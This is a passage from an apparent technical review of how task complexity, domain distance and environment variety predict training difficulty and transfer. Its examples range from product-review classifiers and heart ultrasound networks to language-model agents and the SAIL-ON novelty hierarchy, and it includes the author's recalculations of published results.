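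For language models, a natural equivalent is how often the pretrained model succeeds in many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this would predict the results of further training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on the first attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both had many attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, its earlier attempts should predict the results well. Other studies found that longer training lets a model solve new problems, in which case the forecast would be too pessimistic. Rare successes are also easy to miss. A model that solves a task once in 200 attempts on average has a 73% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

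Some recent work tries to avoid running the model at all. A common approach is to count the steps, tools or lines of code in a task, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, add how unusual each step is:

D = Σ [−log p(situation) − log p(skill | situation)]

The sum covers every step of a solution. With base-2 logarithms, a step adds 4 bits if its situation occurs in half of comparable tasks and the skill it needs has a one-in-eight probability in that situation, so ten such steps add 40 bits. The probabilities are meant to reflect general knowledge rather than any one model's experience, and Fan and colleagues suggest that an AI research agent could estimate them by searching the web.

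They used this idea to make command-line tasks harder by adding steps or replacing situations and skills. After up to 15 rounds of large edits, the success rates of three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had fallen steadily to zero. With small edits, the rates went up and down. Changing the three factors can therefore make a task harder for more than one model. The experiment doesn't show how well D, once calculated, would rank tasks that people wrote for other purposes.

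Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, did test a ranking. They estimated the difficulty of 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks from the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict it from the task descriptions. One language model wrote out its reasoning about each task without attempting it. Smaller models then read this text, and the researchers measured their uncertainty about each next word as an entropy. These are the rank correlations with actual difficulty:

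| Information used | New tasks, familiar benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Meaning of the reasoning, as a list of numbers | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy, from one model | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything combined | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The forecasts are better than chance but weak, especially for a new benchmark. They also only rank tasks within a benchmark and can't show that one domain is harder than another, because Krsteski and Meyer first put the difficulties in every benchmark on the same scale.

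A task's description may not show everything that makes it difficult. One programming task looked about average in difficulty, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. An audit had found that its instructions left out necessary information.

Krsteski and Meyer also criticise a popular score for such forecasts, which measures how often a success gets a higher forecast than a failure. Zhou and colleagues used this score for their demand scales. On Krsteski and Meyer's data, giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.72, because some agents are better than others. Giving each task the average difficulty for its benchmark scored 0.81. Differences between benchmarks could therefore have inflated Zhou and colleagues' results, though differences between models can't have, since each model had its own predictor.

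*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a measure related to PIC called empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actions carry about what happens next. Empowerment and the agents' rewards both fell when puzzles had more boxes to move or more disks to stack. But empowerment is measured from a particular agent's behavior, so it can't be computed before that agent runs.

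### What each forecast requires

The measures that worked best are not cheap:

| Measure | What it requires | How well it tracked difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random weight guessing | 600,000 episodes per task | Poorly, in a later comparison |
| POIC | 56 million episodes per task in the main test | Well, in 12 tasks |
| Diameter, value gaps | A list of all states and what every action does | In some tests only |
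| Effective horizon | The same list, including rewards | Well in 155 environments, poorly as part of a formula across four families |
| Entropy and other text features | About 40,000 tokens per task and results from other tasks | Weakly |

For some of the 155 environments, calculating the effective horizon requires more exploration than training the agent, because they have tens of millions of states and the agents trained for only five million steps. The diameter is even harder to compute, since doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by about 11. These measures help to explain why learning succeeds or fails, but a developer who wants a forecast could often train an agent instead. Forecasting from the text features uses about 25 times fewer tokens than ten trial runs per task, but is much less accurate.

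So difficulty is partly predictable before training, at least among similar environments, and the best predictors account for rewards and what the agent can learn from its early attempts. But even a perfect forecast of training difficulty wouldn't establish that complexity predicts transfer. Reversing the doors, like swapping the boat's controls, would make a robot trained on the old game fail, but it wouldn't change the diameter, the value gaps or the effective horizon for random play.

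## Does complexity add to distance? Text and medical images

A forecast of transfer loss can use distance, complexity or both. Researchers combined the two for product reviews more than a decade ago, and a recent study of heart ultrasound predicted losses from many distances.

### Four kinds of product

Ponomareva and Thelwall (2012), in *Do Neighbours Help?*, trained classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They had 2,000 reviews for each of four kinds of product: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. People use different words to judge different products. "Boring" is common in book reviews but very rare in electronics reviews, where customers write "defective" and "refund". A classifier trained on electronics reviews correctly classified 81.6% of kitchen reviews but only 65.5% of book reviews.

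Two numbers describe each pair of domains. Similarity compares how often the domains use the more frequent words. Complexity is the percentage of rare words, meaning those that occur fewer than three times, and it enters the forecast as a difference rather than a level. In outline, the formula is

accuracy loss = a + b × similarity + c × (target complexity − source complexity)

where a, b and c are constants fitted to known results. Similarity is the same in both directions, but the complexity difference is −1.93 from books to electronics and +1.93 from electronics to books. In an earlier paper, the same two researchers reported that the forecasts from their linear regression were off by 1.5% on average and by 3.4% at worst.

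An error of 1.5% for the combined formula doesn't show how much complexity contributes. *Do Neighbours Help?* lists the similarity, complexity difference and accuracy for all 12 ordered pairs, which allows a rough check. The table shows the errors of straight-line fits to those accuracies, in percentage points:

| Basis of the fit | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| The same average accuracy for every pair | 4.2 | 9.9 |
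| Similarity | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Similarity and complexity difference | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Using similarity to predict accuracy halves the average error, and adding complexity hardly changes it. The remaining errors follow a pattern. Accuracy on book reviews was about 3 points lower than predicted from similarity, whichever product the classifier had learned from. Complexity can't explain this, because DVD reviews are slightly more complex than book reviews on this measure, yet accuracy on them was on average about a point higher than predicted.

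Complexity was more useful for tuning a transfer method. Ponomareva and Thelwall tested an algorithm that scores each target review using the scores of similar reviews from both the source and the target. The best weight for the source reviews was 0.34 from books to electronics and 0.62 from electronics to books. A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so it could not predict this difference. Similarity alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the best weight (calculated from the published values), while similarity and complexity together reached 0.91. This result is suggestive at best because it comes from only four products.

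### The baseline can reverse the result

The check above uses accuracy, not loss, and *Do Neighbours Help?* doesn't state which baseline its "accuracy loss" refers to. The choice matters a great deal for complexity, as a larger set of results shows. Sheoran, Kanojia and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, trained a neural network on Amazon reviews from each of 20 domains and tested it on all 20. The networks scored 81.6% on books and 93.7% on clothing when they had trained on the same domain. These are the results of transfer between the two, in percentage points:

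| Transfer | Accuracy | Loss from the source score | Loss from the local network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books to clothing | 73.9 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| Clothing to books | 67.0 | 26.6 | 14.5 |

Transfer to books, the harder domain, looks much worse when the baseline is the network's own score in the domain it trained on, but better when the baseline is the score of a network trained on books. A regression could therefore give the complexity difference a positive weight with one baseline and a negative weight with the other, even though the networks and reviews are the same.

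When the loss is measured from the source score, a link between complexity and loss may partly reflect how hard the target domain is in itself. Books are harder than clothing even for a local network, so part of the 26.6-point loss has nothing to do with transfer. A complexity measure that predicts this part is still useful to a developer who has no labelled reviews from the target, but it doesn't show that complexity makes transfer itself harder.

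The full table of accuracies allows a test of this distinction. Across the 20 targets, the local network's accuracy correlates at 0.66 with the average accuracy of the 19 networks from other domains, so domains that are hard for the local network tend to be hard for the others too. The loss relative to the local network correlates with local accuracy at 0.65, meaning that easier targets tended to have larger losses, but this depends entirely on the two easiest domains. Without them, the correlation with loss is about zero, while the correlation between local and average outside accuracy is still 0.66.

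This fits the hypothesis that complexity affects the part of the loss that a local agent shares, and distance affects the rest. However, the calculation uses the local network's actual score, which is known only after training, so a complexity measure would have to predict that score beforehand.

### Choosing a source

Sheoran and colleagues compared 11 similarity measures for recommending the best sources for a given target. The target's complexity can't help rank the sources, because it is the same for every candidate. Four of the measures need labelled reviews from the target. One of these is based on "chameleon words", which are positive in one domain and negative in another, as "poignant" is positive for films and negative for beauty products. Another measures how much the entropy changes when the source and target reviews are combined.

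A third measure compares how often the domains use the same words in positive and negative reviews. On its own it did rather poorly, because some pairs of domains share far more opinion words than others. It improved significantly when the researchers added a term for the share of opinion words the two domains have in common.

Overall, more than half of the recommended sources were among the actual best ones. How impressive this is depends on the length of the list, because with 19 candidates, a random list of three would be 16% correct on average and a random list of ten would be 53% correct.

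Remus (2012), in *Domain Adaptation Using Domain Similarity- and Domain Complexity-based Instance Selection*, used both properties to decide how much of a source to keep. For each of 90 pairs of domains, he ranked the 2,000 source reviews by their similarity to the target and kept this share of them:

share kept = 1 − (α × distance + β × |complexity difference|)

The distance is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two domains' word frequencies:

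JS = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two sets of frequencies, M is their average, and H is entropy. Suppose one domain's words are half "great" and half "boring", and the other's are half "great" and half "refund". H is 1 bit for each domain and 1.5 bits for the average, so the divergence is 0.5. It would be 0 if the frequencies were the same and 1 if the domains had no words in common. To measure complexity, Remus repeatedly split a domain's reviews into two random halves and calculated the average divergence between them.

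Classifiers trained on the selected reviews plus 200 target reviews averaged 74.68% accuracy. Using every source review gave 74.25%, and always keeping the most similar 80% gave 74.31%. Adjusting the share for each pair gained only 0.37 points over a fixed share, even though Remus reported the best values of α and β for the same 90 pairs. Some of this gain may come from distance alone.

### Better evidence within a single domain

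The strongest results for text complexity come from classifiers trained and tested in the same domain, so they don't show whether complexity predicts transfer. In *Learning from Domain Complexity*, Remus and Ziegelmayer (2014) calculated four measures for ten domains: the percentage of rare words, word richness (how varied the vocabulary is), relative entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the words are) and corpus homogeneity (how much the texts resemble each other). The measures correlated strongly with a standard classifier's performance, and linear regression on them estimated that performance accurately. *Genre and Domain Dependencies in Sentiment Analysis*, a thesis, also reports a strong linear relation between complexity and accuracy.

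Ponomareva (2014), in *Graph-based approaches for semi-supervised and cross-domain sentiment analysis*, studied both questions with seven kinds of product. Within a domain, the complexity measure that correlated most strongly with the accuracy of two classifiers was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Its average correlation was −0.89, compared with −0.84 for the percentage of rare words.

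These correlations are probably too high. Seven domains give only seven data points, so Ponomareva used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each domain's reviews to get 28 points. A smaller sample of text nearly always has a higher ratio of different words to total words, because common words have less chance to repeat. A classifier trained on fewer reviews also tends to be less accurate. The ratio and the accuracy would therefore be correlated even if all seven domains were equally complex.

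For transfer, Jensen-Shannon divergence had an average correlation of −0.90 with accuracy across 42 pairs of domains. The products fell into two groups, with books, DVDs and music in one and toys, electronics, kitchen and health products in the other. Divergence predicted accuracy very well within the groups, but the correlation almost disappeared between them. Ponomareva concludes that a large divergence can indicate a substantial loss but not predict its size. Complexity might therefore improve the forecast, though the thesis tests the two measures separately, each against a different outcome.

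These text results are now mostly of historical interest. The older classifiers learned what each word implied from the training reviews alone, so they couldn't use a word like "flimsy" if it never occurred there. Most such words already appear in a language model's pretraining text, so rare words and differences in vocabulary should matter less. The model's distance from the target also depends on that pretraining text, not only on the reviews used to adapt it.

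The 20-domain study is somewhere in between, because its networks started with pretrained word vectors, which give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The networks still lost 26.6 points when moved from clothing to books. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' more recent regression, which made forecasts for 15 languages with large language models, the amount of web text mattered more than distance. But moving between languages differs from moving between kinds of review, so the old formulas would need new tests before anyone relied on them for current models.

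### Six collections of heart scans

Elyasi and colleagues predicted losses for networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images. They had six collections of images from different hospitals and scanners, and trained a separate network on each of five. The sixth was only for testing. This gave 25 transfers. They scored each outline by how well it overlapped with an expert's:

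Dice score = 2 × shared area / (area of one outline + area of the other)

If the two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 0.8. The loss on a target image is the network's average score in its source collection minus its score on that image.

The predictors came from 554 features of each image, including brightness, sharpness, texture and the position of the ventricle. Elyasi and colleagues converted each feature into a distance from the source:

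z = |value in the target image − source average| / source standard deviation

Unlike most distances used for text, this one depends on direction. Suppose brightness averages 100 in one collection, with a standard deviation of 5, and 120 in another, with a standard deviation of 20. A typical image from the second collection is 4 standard deviations from the first collection's mean, but a typical image from the first is only 1 from the second's. The distance therefore predicts larger losses for a network trained on a narrow source.

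They compared eleven sets of predictors. The smallest contained only the average and the spread of the network's scores at home. Others added the size of the source collection, overall distances from the source, distances for individual features, or averages for families of related features. The largest set had 143 predictors. The table gives the best result for each test, where R² is the share of the variation in losses that the forecast explains:

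| Results withheld from the predictor | R² | Average error in Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers to one target | 0.609 | 0.081 |
| One source-target pair | 0.612 | 0.082 |
| All transfers from one source | 0.476 | 0.095 |

Withholding a whole target, the stricter test, made almost no difference here, unlike in the translation forecasts by Anugraha and colleagues. New sources were harder to predict than new targets.

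The results are good for such a difficult test, but a developer should expect somewhat weaker ones. Each figure is the best of up to 330 combinations of image features, predictor sets and regression methods, and the best combination differs from row to row. The best forecasts also use features of the ventricle, which require the outline that the network is meant to produce for the target images. Without features of the ventricle and its surroundings, R² for withheld pairs fell from 0.612 to 0.500, and with features of the whole image only, it was 0.476.

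### Which predictors mattered

The distances did most of the work. Elyasi and colleagues sorted the predictors into five groups and tried every combination of them on withheld pairs:

| Groups of predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Overall distances, individual features, family averages, source quality and size | 0.632 |
| The same without source quality and size | 0.626 |
| All five groups | 0.611 |
| Overall distances and individual features | 0.596 |

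The fifth group, which estimates how strongly an image resembles each collection, made the forecast slightly worse. The paper's two rankings of individual predictors differ. In one, the most important predictor is the distance from a target image to the most similar source images, followed by the position of the ventricle. In the other, the most important is the coarseness of the texture inside the ventricle, also expressed as a distance from the source.

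No predictor measures the complexity of the target. The image features include entropy and edge density, which could serve as simple complexity measures, but they enter only as deviations from the source. Some family averages keep the sign of the deviation, so they partly reflect whether a target image has more or less entropy than is usual in the source. This resembles the complexity difference in the text studies, but it is mixed with noise, speckle and other properties. The network's average score on the source indicates how difficult the source is, not the target. The study therefore shows that distance can predict losses moderately well without a separate complexity measure, but not whether adding one would help.

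A simple test of whether two collections look different would have been much less useful. A classifier could identify the right collection from the image features about 97% of the time, so by that measure most pairs are almost as far apart as possible. Yet the average loss ranged from 0.42 to slightly below zero. The network trained on the Unity collection scored higher on the Consensus collection (0.933) than on its own (0.923).

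Some of the distance also came from how the images were framed and had little to do with the heart or the scanner. Cropping every image to the fan-shaped area that the ultrasound covers raised one transfer score from 0.296 to 0.777. As with the underwater vehicle's tolerance intervals, a change in how the system processed its inputs removed much of the problem, so a forecast made before the change would have been far too pessimistic.

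### The influence of one collection

Elyasi and colleagues also tried to predict the average score for each of the 15 possible pairs of collections from a single distance. The results depended heavily on one collection, CAMUS. This table shows R² for withheld pairs, where a negative value means that the forecast did worse than always predicting the average:

| Basis of the distance | All six collections | Without CAMUS |
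|---|---|---|
| Internal features of a network trained to outline the ventricle | 0.852 | 0.371 |
| Features of a network trained to compress and rebuild images | 0.590 | −0.156 |
| Whole-image features such as brightness and texture | 0.640 | −0.637 |

CAMUS was involved in the five worst pairs, so any distance that singled it out would look successful. Removing it also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.093 to 0.052, which makes a low R² more likely even if the forecasts are just as accurate. In the second row, the average error without CAMUS was 0.045, slightly better than the 0.047 from always predicting the average. With so few collections, it's hard to tell whether a measure works in general or only separates one unusual hospital from the rest.

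CAMUS is also a difficult case for the idea that complexity explains why transfer works better in one direction. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while a network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS. Each network scored about 0.93 on its own collection (0.935 and 0.931), so the two collections seem about equally hard for networks trained on them. A complexity measure that tracked this difficulty would be nearly the same for both collections and would not predict the 0.275 gap in transfer scores.

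Elyasi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the lack of variety in the source dataset, CAMUS, whose images come from one hospital, one model of scanner and one probe. CAMUS also had only 1,600 training images, compared with 14,930 in EchoNet-Dynamic. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained on just 288 images from another collection, HMC-QU, scored 0.777 on EchoNet-Dynamic. HMC-QU includes images from two manufacturers' scanners, so the variety of the training images may have mattered more than their number.

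## Does training in a complex environment help transfer?

A developer who expects a system to transfer poorly to the target domain can train it in a different source domain. The poor transfer from the CAMUS heart scans suggests that the choice of source matters. If the source's complexity determines how well an agent transfers, a developer who measures only the target's complexity will miss this effect.

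Most of the evidence comes from agents built by training a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning. The baseline is usually the starting model's own score in the target environment, so a positive or negative result shows whether the extra training raised or lowered that score.

### Four text environments

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, makes the most direct case that training in a complex environment helps transfer. The researchers trained each agent, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as putting two knives in a drawer. In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto marked squares, and in SciWorld, it does simple science experiments.

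The plain starting model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers also made a "warmed-up" one by first training the starting model on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

Two numbers describe each source environment. *State information richness* is the average number of characters in the text of a state. *Planning complexity* is the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. Both numbers come from 128 attempts by the warmed-up model in each environment.

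To score a source, they ranked the agents in each target, treating differences of less than half a point as ties, and added up the ranks. A low total means that agents from that source did well elsewhere:

| Source | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank total, warmed-up model | Rank total, plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | not tested |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 2 |
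| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 4 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 2 |

The paper concludes that the best training environments for transfer combine information-rich states with long plans. WebShop has long states but needs little planning, while ALFWorld's states are short. Realism and similar wording mattered less. Warmed-up agents trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13.0% in SciWorld, and agents trained in the more realistic ALFWorld scored 10.0%.

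However, the warmed-up model had scored 18.0% in SciWorld before either kind of training. Training lowered the score in 16 of the 18 combinations of starting model, source and target, so the study mostly compares how much each source lowers it.

A source environment might do less damage simply because the agent learned less there. SciWorld training raised the home score by only 20.2 points, compared with 60.6 for ALFWorld. A check with longer training in Sokoban and SciWorld increased their home gains to 68.4 and 41.8 points, and both environments kept their places in the ranking. This largely rules out the explanation for Sokoban. The check is less convincing for SciWorld, which still had a smaller home gain than ALFWorld and had supplied over four fifths of the warm-up examples.

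### What the two numbers measure

Neither number predicts the warmed-up model's ranking very well. The rank correlation with good transfer is 0.4 for characters and 0.6 for steps (calculated from the published values). With only four sources, an unrelated measure would reach 0.6 or more by chance about one time in five. Adding the two ranks raises the correlation to 0.8, but the researchers chose these two properties after seeing the results.

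The result also depends on the starting model. ALFWorld was the worst source for the warmed-up model but tied with Sokoban as the best source for the plain model. The plain model's ranking covers only three sources, with two targets for each.

The paper labels ALFWorld's 42.0 steps "medium" and SciWorld's 43.5 "high". If the number of steps per attempt had a standard deviation of 12 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error of that difference would be 1.5 steps, as large as the difference itself.

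Because failures count as 50 steps, the average number of steps mainly reflects how often the model fails. In Sokoban, the warmed-up model succeeded 14.1% of the time, so failures alone would account for about 43 of the 44.0 average steps. The four environments rank in the same order by success rate as by steps. "Planning complexity" here therefore means how difficult the source environment is for one model, and a stronger model could produce a different order.

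The character count has a different weakness, in that much of Sokoban's "richness" seems to be fixed text. The Sokoban example in the paper is about 3,000 characters long, close to the published average, but only if the count includes the rules of the game and the instructions for answering, which stay the same at every step. The list of objects on the current grid is about 400 characters long.

### Adding irrelevant text

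The researchers also changed one property directly by adding irrelevant sentences to the states while keeping the tasks and rewards the same. This is better evidence than a correlation across four environments. An ALFWorld agent might read about a dusty mug unrelated to its task, a WebShop agent saw extra advertisements, and a Sokoban agent read about objects outside the grid.

They calculate the gain from this change as

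gain = (total score in the targets with added text − total without) / total without

For the warmed-up model trained in WebShop, the three target scores add up to 39.8 without the added text and 53.1 with it, so the gain is 33.4%. The same calculation reproduces the published gains for the warmed-up model but not for the plain one:

| Starting model | Source | Published gain | Recalculated gain |
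|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ALFWorld | 32.6% | 19.9% |
| Plain | WebShop | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Plain | Sokoban | 42.5% | 29.6% |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The paper's text also gives 7.0% for the plain model trained in ALFWorld, but its table gives 32.6%. The abstract in the later ICLR listing repeats the same claims without corrected figures.

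The recalculated gains are smaller but all positive. Scores rose in 11 of the 15 cases, fell in three and stayed the same in one. But 14 of the 15 scores remained below the starting model's, so the added text reduced the damage but rarely produced a net improvement.

It is also unclear whether richer states caused the gains. The irrelevant sentences were chosen at random, so they made the states more varied as well as longer. An agent may have learned to ignore details that change at random, which would help in a new environment. Adding the same irrelevant sentences to every state would test the effect of length alone, but the paper reports no such comparison.

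Letting the model reason step by step during training had a much larger effect in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model scored 30.5% on WebShop if it had been allowed to reason this way, and 1.0% if it had not.

### Other models rank the sources differently

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game) and BabyAI (a grid world). Training in one environment raised scores in the others by 3.3 points on average for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

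Training in ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3. In the Meta study, the same kind of training lowered the plain Llama model's WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2. The source and target are the same in both studies, apart from details of the set-up, so their complexity can't explain why one score rose and the other fell.

The published scores also allow a rough comparison between the influence of the source and that of the target. The table shows the average change in points when each environment was the source, and when it was the target:

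| Environment | Source, 3B model | Source, 7B model | Target, 3B model | Target, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +6.3 | +4.8 | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| SearchQA | +4.7 | +5.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextCraft | −0.7 | +6.7 | +6.2 | +4.2 |
| ALFWorld | +4.9 | +3.1 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| BabyAI | +1.4 | −3.2 | +4.4 | +10.6 |

TextCraft was the worst source environment for the smaller model and the best for the larger one. The rank correlation between the two models' results is −0.3 for sources and 0.6 for targets. Five environments are too few to be conclusive, but in this study the target's effect was more consistent across models than the source's. An intrinsic measure of the source would rank the environments the same way for both models, so it would predict transfer poorly for at least one of them.

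Xi and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld and SearchQA are hard to transfer to because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. Neither the number of states nor the length of a state's description measures how exact actions must be or how much feedback the environment gives.

They think agents come to rely on BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. After training on BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, but the smaller model's rose from 15.3 to 28.4, which doesn't fit this explanation. Liu and Sjoqvist tested the explanation in a student project at Stanford and concluded that the interface was not the cause. They blame a lack of variety in the training tasks.

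### Harder tasks in the same environment

Whole environments differ in many ways. Xi and colleagues avoided some of these differences by splitting the tasks within each environment into easy and hard ones, based on how often the 7B model solved them before training. They then trained separate agents on each half.

Averaged over the five environments, 7B agents trained on hard tasks scored 5.3 points higher on hard tests and 1.7 points higher on easy tests than those trained on easy tasks. This resembles the gravity example, where training under the harder condition also covered the easier one. 3B agents trained on hard tasks scored 2.7 points higher on hard tests but 3.0 points lower on easy ones. Harder training tasks may help only an agent that succeeds often enough to learn from them. In most cases, training on easy tasks first and then hard ones worked best.

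### Three kinds of complexity

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) kept the environment fixed and changed only the questions. The agents search computer-generated articles about invented people. In the basic version, the questions are chains of up to seven links, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" In a second version, half the questions compare the results of two such chains, such as by asking who is older. In a third, half the questions contain two or three extra conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading".

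The researchers trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on each version and tested them on questions about the real world. Training on the basic version transferred at least as well overall as training on either of the others. Training on comparison questions helped the models answer real comparison questions, most clearly for the model that had been weaker at them. Adding extra conditions made transfer worse, because rare details let the agents find the right article by searching for the whole question, so they never had to learn to break a question into steps.

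By most of the measures described so far, a question with more conditions is more complex, but it was easier for an agent that had found the shortcut. The length of the smallest successful policy might have fallen, though nobody calculated it. If it did fall, that measure would have predicted the direction of the change.

The experiment also supports the claim that a source need not be realistic. Training the 3B Qwen model on real Wikipedia questions gave better results on three older tests based on similar material (an average of 56.7, against 52.2 for the invented world), but training it in the invented world gave better results on three newer tests. Kabra and colleagues think real facts let an agent answer from memory. One pair of tests uses the same questions, with real names in one test and invented names in the other. The model scored 8 points higher with the real names before training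 and 11 points higher after training on Wikipedia, but this gap disappeared after training in the invented world.

*EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) argues the opposite, attributing transfer to realism, along with quality and diversity. *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a workshop version of the work, reports that training in a simulated customer support department raised a model's success rate on new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. This result compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether a less realistic environment would have worked as well.

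### Matching the target's complexity

The best source may also depend on the target. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with data that contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. They generated many of these grids with random rules, trained a language model to predict how the grids would develop, and then trained it on ordinary text or code.

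The measure of complexity is the size of the data after compression with the program gzip, divided by its original size, which is a practical stand-in for description length. This ratio is low for predictable grids and high for chaotic ones.

Grids with ratios above 50% were the best preparation for web text, which has a ratio of 60–70%. For computer code, which has a ratio of 32%, grids with ratios between 30% and 40% worked best. More complexity was not always better, and the useful measure seems to be the difference in complexity between source and target, as in the older formulas for product reviews.

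With four bands of complexity and two targets, both matches would occur by chance one time in 16. Grids and text also differ in ways that affect gzip compression, so equal ratios may not mean equal complexity. Still, this is one of the few experiments that vary the source's complexity on a continuous scale and test it against more than one target.

### Variety

The complexity of training environments is separate from their variety. For example, a thousand copies of a hard puzzle are complex but not varied. Many studies change both complexity and variety. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules.

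The evidence that variety helps transfer is more consistent than the evidence that complexity does. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on increasingly large sets of environments and tested them in 50 others. Every model did better when trained on more environments. Adding more data from the same environment was not enough, even though a single environment could generate unlimited problems.

*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978. The average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. About half of the total gain came from one domain, web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

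Adding environments can also add harder ones, so these studies don't fully separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) comes closer because it keeps the world the same and varies the tasks along one axis at a time. In a test with continuous movements, the transfer gap shrank from about −0.95 with one training variant to about −0.5 with 1,000, where 0 means no gap.

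Variety could help because a varied source is more likely to include something that resembles the target, in which case the distance between source and target explains the benefit. *TRON* (2026), which provides 520 environments for reasoning about pictures, found that training on one group of them transferred better to tests of the same ability than to tests with the same visual format. It argues for variety because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a future task will need. By this reasoning, a developer who knows the target well has less need for a varied source.

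### Larger models

Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are small by the standards of late 2026, so damage found in them may not occur in larger ones. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on office tasks that involved no programming. The model's success rate on new office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which describes the same work, reports that the model also improved by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair test, and by 2.8 points on a test of command-line tasks. These figures come from a single training run.

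In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, whose projects take hours and are unlike anything in the training set. But that test has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five.

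Neither experiment varied the source's complexity. Surge AI, the company behind both, designed the office tasks to require long chains of dependent steps and work that meets several connected requirements at once. It also included 27 kinds of work. The gain in software repair could therefore come from the tasks' complexity, their variety or simply more practice at working as an agent. Training copies of the same model on simple and complex tasks, with few and many kinds of work in each case, would separate the effects of complexity and variety. Giving every copy the same amount of training would control for practice.

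## Predictions for robots, vehicles and open-world agents

A poor forecast does more harm when the agent steers a robot or a car, or takes part in a military mission, than when the worst outcome is a low benchmark score. SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme behind much of the research on novelty, aimed to prepare agents for surprises in such high-risk settings, though it ran most of its tests in games.

### How SAIL-ON tested its agents

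*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023, in which ten teams built agents and six evaluated them. The programme aimed to find principles for measuring novelty, build agents that cope with it, and test them in several domains, including Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole, Polycraft World and image recognition. The evaluators hid the novelties from the teams that built the agents so that the designers could not prepare for them.

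The programme sorted novelties into a hierarchy, which it revised several times. The final version has eight levels:

| Level | What changes | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't act by themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others that act | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How others behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
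| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece also costs the agent one of its own |
| Environment | Conditions not tied to any one thing | All pieces move forward a square every three turns |
| Goals | What others are trying to do | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Chains of changes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Langley (2019) treated an early list of nine types of change as a tentative ranking by difficulty in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*. If the ranking is right, agents should recover more easily from new kinds of object or changed attributes than from changes to interactions or capabilities. Langley presented this as a hypothesis that researchers could test once they had specified the tasks.

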